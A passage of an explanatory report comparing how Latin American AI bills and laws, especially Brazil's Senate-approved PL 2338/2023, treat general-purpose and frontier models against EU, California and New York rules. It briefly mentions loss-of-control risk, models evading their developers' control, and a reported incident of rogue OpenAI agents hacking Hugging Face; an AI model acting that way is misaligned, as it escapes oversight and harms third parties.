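# How Latin American AI legislation handles general-purpose and frontier models

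## What are general-purpose and frontier models, and how do Europe and the United States regulate them?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. For example, the same model behind a chatbot may draft letters, write software, tutor a child and answer a bank's customers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time, so the label moves to newer models as the technology advances.

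Latin American legislators are deciding how far their AI laws should cover general-purpose and frontier models. As of December 2026, Peru and El Salvador have passed AI laws. Brazil's Federal Senate approved a bill on 10 December 2024 that is still before the Chamber of Deputies, and another bill is in Chile's Senate. Most of the region's texts sort AI systems by how people use them. The main rules to compare them with are those of the European Union (EU), which started with the same approach and later added a chapter on models, and those of California and New York, which passed laws that cover only frontier models.

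### Why use-based tiers fit these models badly

A law with use-based risk tiers sets duties by what a system is for. It bans a few uses, such as unfair scoring of citizens, and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring. For limited-risk uses, it requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A company that sells software to rank job applicants, for example, knows the software's purpose before building it. It can therefore check on old applications whether the software marks women down, and it can warn employers when not to rely on the scores.

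The developer of a general-purpose model has no such purpose to test against, because its customers choose the uses afterwards and it may never hear of many of them. If the hiring company builds its product on that model, it knows the use but did not train the model and cannot see the training data or the developer's test results. A purely use-based law puts the duties on the hiring company, although the developer holds this information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models gives this as a reason for placing duties on model developers too: companies that build on a model need to understand its capabilities and limits before they can meet their own obligations.

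Other dangers come from what a model can do, whatever product it is built into. A model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability inside a homework app, which a use-based law might well put in a low-risk tier. People testing the app for its declared purpose would not look for such abilities, but the model's developer could do so before release. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), that is also the last good time to look, because nobody can recall the copies.

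Use-based risk tiers are still needed because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's own data and on what managers do with the scores, and a model developer cannot check either. The argument is therefore for a second set of duties alongside the use-based ones. Europe came to this idea late. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, from April 2021, did not mention general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act that entered into force in August 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

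### What the EU requires of every general-purpose model

The AI Act distinguishes a system, which is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, from a model, which is the trained component inside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the legal definition of a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

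"Significant generality" is open to interpretation, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a numerical threshold in its guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Floating-point operations are the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. The threshold is only a guide, because a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

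The Act calls the developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation, including the training process and the results of evaluations, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand it and to meet their own duties;
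- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

These duties mostly require providers to document information and share it. They don't limit what a model can do. The documentation for downstream companies addresses the hiring company's problem. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

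Open-source developers have fewer obligations. If a provider releases a model under a free licence, without charging for it, and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, it does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which matters because some of the most capable models are available for download.

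### The extra duties for systemic risk

In EU law, systemic risk means large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale through the chain of products that depend on the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider test results, the number of users, or the model's access to tools when deciding.

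Because compute is only a proxy for capability, providers can contest a classification based on it. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. In the same notice, it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

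It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can do so without a new law, but the text consolidated in July 2026 still has the old figure. Any Latin American legislature that writes a compute threshold into a statute faces the same risk of it becoming outdated, and will need to decide who may update it.

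Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

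The EU AI Act sets out its rules for general-purpose models only briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the detail. The Code is voluntary. Providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

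That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers. The list is useful for reading other countries' laws, since a bill may use the words "systemic risk" without referring to any of these.

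A signatory to the Code first writes a safety framework stating what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as a model grows more capable. Before release, it identifies the risks, runs evaluations (normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff) and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises these steps. After release, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

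The company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and produces most of the evidence. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups object that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

### The European timetable after the Digital Omnibus

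The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk uses. It did not change the dates for models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties, including through fines |
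| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules for general-purpose models, a late addition to the Act, became enforceable sixteen months before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original design. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's role. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

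The Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It started with documents, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on the number of recent safety incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also relays a warning from the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that there are likely to be more incidents like the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is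 too early to know how the Office will act when a company's answers fall short.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers only "frontier models". It defines these as broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and it has no tiers of use. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

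The law's subject is "catastrophic risk", and the definition is unusually exact. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
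- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but not discrimination, privacy or disinformation, which take up much of the European debate.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. When it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal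 use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires a company to write its own framework of rules and follow it. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and companies don't need permission to release a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency, to build up evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Its weakness is that a company can comply by following a lax framework. The law partly addresses this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report dangers, so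 a company with a lax framework would at least have to be open about it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now follows much the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments kept the original threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped a test based on the cost of training, and adopted California's two classes of developer (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing risk and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

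Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, which is shorter than California's usual deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York also gives a standing regulator, its Department of Financial Services, broad power to write further rules. This makes New York's law easier to adjust than a statute that fixes every detail in its text.

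### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and the White House has opposed the states that have. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

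Existing US federal measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

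Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which the news outlet Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
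- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### A worked example

A standard approximation shows which of these thresholds a given model crosses:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

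Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

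6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of the Californian one. If the developer places the model on the EU market, it must notify the Commission. It has the four general duties and the four additional ones unless it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than one would expect from this figure. Publishing the weights under a free licence would not exempt the developer from any of these duties.

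In California, the same model triggers none of SB 53's duties, whatever the developer's revenue, and the RAISE Act will not cover it in January either. At 400 billion parameters, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so a long second stage of training could push a model over the threshold.

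A company might adapt this model, say to summarise Brazilian court files, and sell the result in Europe. Under European Commission guidelines, it becomes a model provider itself only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. Very few companies that adapt models will use nearly that much. For the rest, the AI Act's requirements depend on what their product is for.

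## What do the region's AI strategies and bills mostly deal with?

Latin American legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills since 2023. Most either address particular uses and abuses, such as fake sexual images, fraud and election material, or set out general risk tiers. None of the main published counts of these bills lists general-purpose models as a subject. The national strategies and regional declarations are mostly about ethics, skills and adoption, and place no legal duties on model developers.

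### Hundreds of bills and few laws

In *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025) counted 193 initiatives that legislators or governments had introduced in 13 countries between 1 January 2021 and 15 September 2025. The count excludes at least 29 bills that legislatures had already shelved. The researchers work for Niubox, a consultancy on regulation and public affairs, and compiled the list from official and academic sources with help from local experts. They assigned each initiative one main subject and one legislative stage, and labelled it regulatory, enabling or mixed.

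Argentina (49) and Mexico (48) account for half of the initiatives. Peru has 34, Brazil 21, Chile 14 and Colombia 13. Costa Rica and Ecuador have four each, Panama and Paraguay two each, El Salvador and Venezuela one each, and Uruguay none. Legislatures were discussing 120 of the initiatives and had not begun to debate another 63. Nine were in force, and one had passed but was awaiting promulgation. These figures are rough. The report names only five laws in force, although its tally has nine, and its chapter on Mexico mentions more than 100 initiatives since 2024, more than twice the 48 in the tally.

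*Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, lists a larger number, 716 regulatory instruments in 23 countries and territories as of 3 July 2026. Its database includes decrees, resolutions and subnational rules as well as bills, along with shelved proposals and texts that mention AI only in passing. Brazil has 212 instruments, Mexico 126, Colombia 101, Argentina 95 and Peru 73.

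The broader criteria don't fully explain why Brazil comes first in this count and only fourth in the Niubox tally. Silva and Garcia's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America* excludes withdrawn bills and those not introduced by legislators, yet still counts 94 in Brazil. The Niubox report therefore probably understates Brazil's share, and its breakdown by subject gives too little weight to Brazilian legislators' priorities.

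The Andes database has 156 new instruments for 2023, 216 for 2024 and 206 for 2025, but no more than 38 for any earlier year. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez et al., 2025), which covers an earlier edition of the database, notes that the increase coincided with the spread of ChatGPT but doesn't claim that one caused the other. The latest figures suggest that the increase has let up, although Gutiérrez has called it a regulatory "tsunami" that has not. The database contains only 26 new instruments for the first half of 2026, whereas the earlier edition already had 109 for 2025 by the end of May. Late entries may narrow the gap but probably won't close it.

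Of the 716 instruments, 113 have passed and 165 have been archived. In the May 2025 edition, authorities had approved 6% of the texts centred on AI and 37% of those that mention it only in passing. Decrees and resolutions, which governments can issue without a long debate, may explain part of this difference. Gutiérrez and Hurtado find that narrow reforms, such as a change to one article of a criminal code, advance more easily than comprehensive laws. A rule for general-purpose models would normally belong in a comprehensive law, the kind of bill that passes least often.

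### What the bills are about

The Niubox team sorted its 193 initiatives by main subject as follows.

| Main subject | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Crimes and heavier sentences | 40 |
| General legal framework for AI | 37 |
| Institutions and public policy | 25 |
| Education and training | 17 |
| Promotion of technology | 13 |
| Copyright and other intellectual property | 7 |
| Consumer protection | 7 |
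| Protection of children | 6 |
| Data protection | 3 |
| Everything else, including elections, labelling and labour rights | 38 |

They class 114 of the initiatives (59%) as regulatory, 51 as enabling and 28 as mixed, and criticize this balance. They argue that the region suffers from "tecnopánico" (techno-panic), with legislators starting from fear and control when they should be helping companies and public services adopt AI. They present El Salvador's law, which mainly promotes AI, as an alternative.

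Niubox writes for business leaders as well as policymakers. Its numbers don't show that the region is panicking, because it counts any bill that mainly imposes obligations, restrictions or controls as regulatory. A bill that lengthens the prison sentence for making fake sexual images of a colleague would therefore count the same as one that requires AI companies to get a licence. Only 37 initiatives propose a general framework, the type most likely to burden developers. The report is more persuasive when it argues that bills duplicate existing law, since many of the acts that the criminal bills would punish are already crimes, whatever tool the offender uses.

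Much of the criminal legislation concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The bills would punish sexual deepfakes made without consent, fake images of minors, impersonation and fraud. Silva and Garcia found a similar emphasis in 124 bills from ten countries: 44 are criminal, slightly more than the 41 that regulate how people develop and use AI. But 36 of the 44 are Brazilian, and none are from Colombia, Peru or Uruguay.

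The Niubox table understates the attention given to children because it assigns each bill only one subject. Silva and Garcia counted a bill under every group it protects and found 16 that protect children, the same number as for consumers and more than for any other specific group of people. Another seven protect women. The bills on children and women mainly seek to prevent the misuse of people's images and data in sexual content. Intellectual property comes up in 19 bills. Only four, all from Brazil, deal with workers, and they seek to prevent companies from dismissing staff because AI can replace them.

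Elections are another common theme. "Deepfake", "criminal code" and "electoral code" were among the most frequent terms in Gutiérrez and colleagues' summaries of the 572 instruments they had by May 2025. Some electoral rules already apply. For example, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court issued a resolution in 2024 on the use of generative AI in elections.

Other texts encourage the state to use AI. Gutiérrez and Hurtado classify 91 instruments as authorising AI in sectors such as health, justice and education. Policing is the most common subject of state-level proposals in Brazil. *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* (Bocchini, 2026) reports on a dossier by IDMJR, a group that campaigns against state violence. IDMJR identified 183 AI proposals in five state assemblies between 2023 and 2025. Public security made up 48% of them, mostly cameras, drones and facial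 recognition, and education 22%. Few national counts would include these state proposals, although they may affect more people in the near term than any rule on frontier models.

### Nobody has counted the texts that cover models

There appears to be no published count of how many Latin American texts name general-purpose, foundation or frontier models. ("Foundation model" is another term for a large model that companies adapt to many products.) Researchers have counted other narrow topics. CNTI's *Latin America and the Caribbean* covers 80 proposals, of which five mention journalism and seven address freedom of expression.

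The usual method, sorting each bill by a single main objective, would also hide any provisions on models. CELE's *Thematic overview of AI regulation in Latin America by country* (2025), from an observatory at the Universidad de Palermo in Argentina, sorts bills this way, as does the Niubox team. Brazil's Senate text has rules for general-purpose models, but this method would count it only as a general framework.

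Duties on model developers fit most naturally in a general AI law, and Gutiérrez and Hurtado class only 109 of their 716 instruments as general. Another 268 deal with AI in one specific area, such as criminal or labour law. In the remaining 339, AI is a secondary matter or the text simply authorises its use. Even if every general instrument covered models, that would be roughly 15% of the total.

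The real share is probably much smaller. In Silva and Garcia's sample, only a Brazilian text defines systemic risk, which it links to generative AI. Bills from Argentina, Colombia and Chile also use European risk vocabulary but do not define systemic risk. The sample excludes Mexico and bills introduced by governments, so this is not a full survey.

The leading general bills regulate AI according to its use. FPF's *AI Regulation in Latin America* compares proposals from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, and all six rank AI systems by risk. Colombia's bill, for example, lists personal assistants and generators of synthetic content as limited-risk, so a chatbot that runs on a frontier model could fall into that tier. Its operator would then have to provide users with little more than disclosure and a way to opt out.

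Gutiérrez and Hurtado summarise a July 2026 seminar where specialists in the region discussed signs that the risk tiers are out of date because they were designed before generative AI became widespread. The alternative gaining ground there was "digital sovereignty", which would start by examining where a country depends on others for infrastructure, data, models and talent. Models matter in this debate because foreign companies control them, so the approach would not necessarily lead anyone to test them for dangerous abilities.

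### The national strategies

A national AI strategy sets out what a government intends to do, usually about research, skills, investment and its own use of AI. It can assign work to ministries, but only a law or regulation can place duties on companies.

| Country | Main documents | Focus or status |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Strategy of 2021 (EBIA); AI plan for 2024–2028 (PBIA) | Ethical, scientific and economic development; the plan adds investment in computing and Portuguese-language models |
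| Chile | Policy of 2021, updated in 2024 | Skills and infrastructure, adoption, governance and ethics |
| Colombia | CONPES 3975 (2019); CONPES 4144 (2025) | The 2019 policy covers ethical use, talent and evidence for regulation; the 2025 one updates the strategy |
| Uruguay | Strategy for 2024–2030 | Innovation, ethics of algorithms, participatory governance |
| Costa Rica | Strategy for 2024–2027 | Ethical use, with priority for health, the bioeconomy and decarbonisation |
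| Peru | Strategy for 2026–2030 | Approved in April 2026, after the country's AI law and regulation |
| Argentina | Plan of 2019 | No progress after the change of government |
| Mexico | None as of November 2025 | Separate initiatives without a common plan |

Fernández de Córdova and colleagues describe strategies built on transparency, human rights and ethics. They mention no programme for testing large models and no preparations for mass harm. This is only weak evidence that the strategies contain neither, because a summary can leave things out.

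The principles in Chile's policy come closer to safety. The government approved the update, which applies until 2031, by decree in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 as Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025). One principle is that people should be able to control and monitor AI systems properly. Another, on robustness and security, is that developers and users should minimise foreseen and unforeseen harm, and that systems should resist attempts by third parties to alter them for illegal purposes.

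These two principles address loss of control and misuse only in very broad terms. Neither specifies a test, a level of acceptable risk or a body to check developers' work. They apply equally to a frontier model and to a program that recommends films. The policy also calls AI a "general-purpose technology", an economics term for inventions that raise productivity across many industries, as electricity did. The term supports an argument for adopting AI quickly and does not refer to general-purpose models.

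The policy commits the Chilean state to an action plan of 177 measures across 14 ministries and public bodies. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues report that 78% of the measures were under way or complete by April 2025. For companies, the policy's principles are guidance. Similarly, Colombia's national council for economic and social policy uses its CONPES documents to assign tasks to government bodies. Brazil's 2021 strategy is a statement of principles with little practical effect on AI systems already in use, according to the Niubox report. Argentina has issued guidance on ethical development, as well as a September 2024 guide on transparency and data protection that is expressly non-binding.

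When governments in the region deal directly with large models, they often want to build them. Brazil's AI plan is one example, and Chile led another, Latam-GPT, which Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes as the first open-source language model trained on data from Latin America. At its launch in February 2026, Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to take part in AI's development. Governments with this goal have a reason to worry about rules that would burden developers with few resources. They could still regulate frontier models, since a compute threshold like California's would not cover much smaller regional projects.

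### UNESCO and the regional declarations

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has given the region much of its common vocabulary. Its member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation takes a human-centred approach and, as FPF notes, stresses social justice and environmental sustainability. Several Latin American bills cite it alongside the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Argentina based its 2023 ethical AI recommendations on UNESCO's, Chile updated its policy partly to match them, and Costa Rica signed an agreement with UNESCO to build the Recommendation's principles into its national strategy.

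UNESCO also has a Readiness Assessment Methodology for judging how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. Chile was the first country to complete it, in 2023, after discussions with more than 300 people. Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay have since completed it too. The method assesses a country's institutions and capacities, so a government can complete it without learning what any particular model can do. UNESCO adopted the Recommendation about a year before ChatGPT was released, and countries that rely on it for their principles need another source for rules on frontier models.

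Governments have built on this with regional declarations. Chile, UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, convened the summit that produced the Santiago Declaration in October 2023. It was meant to promote ethical AI and give Latin America and the Caribbean a common voice in global debates. BNamericas' *New AI bills being discussed in Latin America's congresses* reported that 17 countries signed a further commitment in Cartagena, Colombia, in 2024, on governance, education and the growth of local AI industries. The Montevideo Declaration followed later that year.

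None of the three declarations binds its signatories. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues credit them with aligning priorities, making technical cooperation and training easier, and trying out minimum standards for governance and education. Such cooperation could help small countries share experts they could not afford alone. But the declarations have not given the region a common regulator or law, and each country is still writing its own law.

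A second Declaration of Montevideo, dated 24 March 2026, is easy to confuse with the first. It came from a meeting of parliamentarians that Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies hosted with the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy. According to IGF (2026), the meeting was about strengthening parliaments' role in digital governance.

In September 2025, Uruguay became the first Latin American country to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty would bind Uruguay once ratified, but its obligations fall on states. Uruguay would still need domestic rules to impose specific duties on companies that develop frontier models.

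## What would Brazil's Senate-approved bill require of general-purpose models?

The version of PL 2338/2023 that Brazil's Federal Senate approved on 10 December 2024 combines use-based risk tiers with a short set of rules for general-purpose and generative AI. Every developer of such a system would have to assess its risks. If the system carries "systemic risk", the developer would also have to meet seven requirements, most of them about documentation, before releasing it commercially. The text sets no compute threshold, and the developer is the first to judge whether its system carries systemic risk.

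The Senate added a revised text of the bill to the file on 19 December 2024 and sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Articles 29 to 33 of the revised text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024) contain the rules for general-purpose models.

### Definitions without a threshold

Article 4 defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. Such a system can perform a wide variety of tasks, including ones it was not specifically developed for, and can be built into different products. The article defines generative AI as a model specifically designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

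The EU's AI Act separates models from systems, but the Senate text mixes them. It defines a "developer" as someone who develops a system, but Article 30 requires the developer to describe its "model". A company that publishes only a model's weights might therefore argue that it has not developed a system. Article 30 largely rules out that argument by covering systems supplied as stand-alone models.

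The bill usually refers to "general-purpose and generative" systems. There is good evidence that this covers systems of either kind, although read literally it would cover only those that are both. Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur responsible for the text, explained in *Complementação de Voto* (3 December 2024) that an amendment had added generative systems to an article that already covered general-purpose ones. The distinction matters for a program that only makes images, but hardly at all for large language models, which are both.

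Article 4 defines systemic risk as any potential harm from general-purpose and generative systems that has a "significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Unlike the EU's definition, it does not mention capabilities or how advanced a model is.

A fairly weak model could therefore qualify. Suppose a company trains a Portuguese-language chatbot with a hundredth of the compute in the EU's threshold, and millions of Brazilians use it to find out which welfare benefits they can claim. If it regularly gives poor people wrong answers, a regulator could reasonably find that it has a significant impact on social rights. It's less clear how the definition treats a very capable model that few people use but could help someone attack a power grid. Such an attack would violate people's rights, including the right to life, but the regulator would have to make that argument without support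 in the text.

Articles 4 and 29 to 33 don't mention training compute, test scores or numbers of users, so the bill has no figure that can go out of date, as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may already have done. But a developer can't work out in advance whether the stricter rules apply, and two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

### Who decides that a system carries systemic risk?

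Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that sorts a system by its degree of risk before release. The assessment must identify the expected levels of risk, "including potential systemic risk". Developers must also document how they developed the system. For most AI systems, Article 12 makes the assessment voluntary.

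The developer must consider what it can reasonably expect people to use the system for, along with the criteria in the bill's section on high risk. That section lists twelve high-risk uses, such as recruitment and help with medical diagnosis, and ten criteria that regulators can use to add more. Some of the criteria suit a frontier model quite well, such as a high potential for systemic damage, for example to cybersecurity, or a system so opaque that people would struggle to control or supervise it. Other criteria concern discriminatory bias, access to public services and harm to children.

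These criteria were designed to classify uses, so a developer assessing whether its model is dangerous in general must work from a list of particular applications. Separate rules for models are meant to solve this problem. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria or how large an impact must be to count as significant.

Articles 29 to 33 don't require the developer to send its assessment to anyone, but under Article 12 a sectoral authority (a federal body that regulates one part of the economy, such as banking or health) can ask to see it. The Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), Brazil's data protection authority, can work with the sectoral authorities to reclassify a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. The ANPD can also order an algorithmic impact assessment, a fuller study of effects on fundamental rights that the bill otherwise requires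 only for high-risk systems.

Because Article 12 covers a system's degree of risk in general, the power to reclassify probably extends to systemic risk, although this isn't explicit in the text. Even then, the ANPD would need a reason to examine the model. Providers whose models meet the EU's compute threshold must notify the regulator even if they believe their model is harmless. In Brazil, a developer that concludes its model carries no systemic risk can file the assessment and release the model.

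### The seven requirements before release

Article 30 applies to developers of systems with systemic risk. Before making such a system available or putting it on the market for commercial purposes, they must:

- describe the general-purpose model;
- document the tests and analyses carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that remain after development and that they cannot mitigate;
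- use only datasets that were lawfully collected and processed, with adequate data governance, especially for personal data;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- apply the relevant standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste;
- write clear technical documentation and instructions for other developers, distributors and deployers.

The second requirement obliges the developer to record its tests but doesn't name any that it must run, such as adversarial testing or an evaluation by outsiders. A company that tested very little could formally comply by accurately documenting what it did, unless the regulator read "identify and manage" as implying a minimum level of testing.

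A developer must document the risks it could not remove, but the bill sets no level of remaining risk that would block release. The bill is stricter with public bodies, which under Article 23 must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in its impact assessment. Article 17 requires all developers and deployers to ensure that their systems are secure, which might support tougher rules later, but Article 30 has no equivalent of the EU duty to protect a model and its hardware from attack.

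The energy requirement has an economic aim as well as an environmental one. In an earlier report, the *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November 2024, rapporteur Gomes linked the bill's stronger sustainability language to attracting data centres to Brazil, which has a clean energy supply.

Brazil's bill applies two of the seven requirements, the training-data summary and the documentation for companies that build on the model, only in cases of systemic risk, while the EU applies them to all providers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exception for the documentation. The Câmara dos Deputados' slide presentation *Apresentação do PL 2338/23* supports this reading, listing the model description, the risk documentation and the data summary as duties "em caso de risco sistêmico" (in case of systemic risk). The systemic-risk classification therefore matters more in Brazil than in Europe,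 and the developer that makes it has a strong interest in the result.

### Duties that apply without systemic risk

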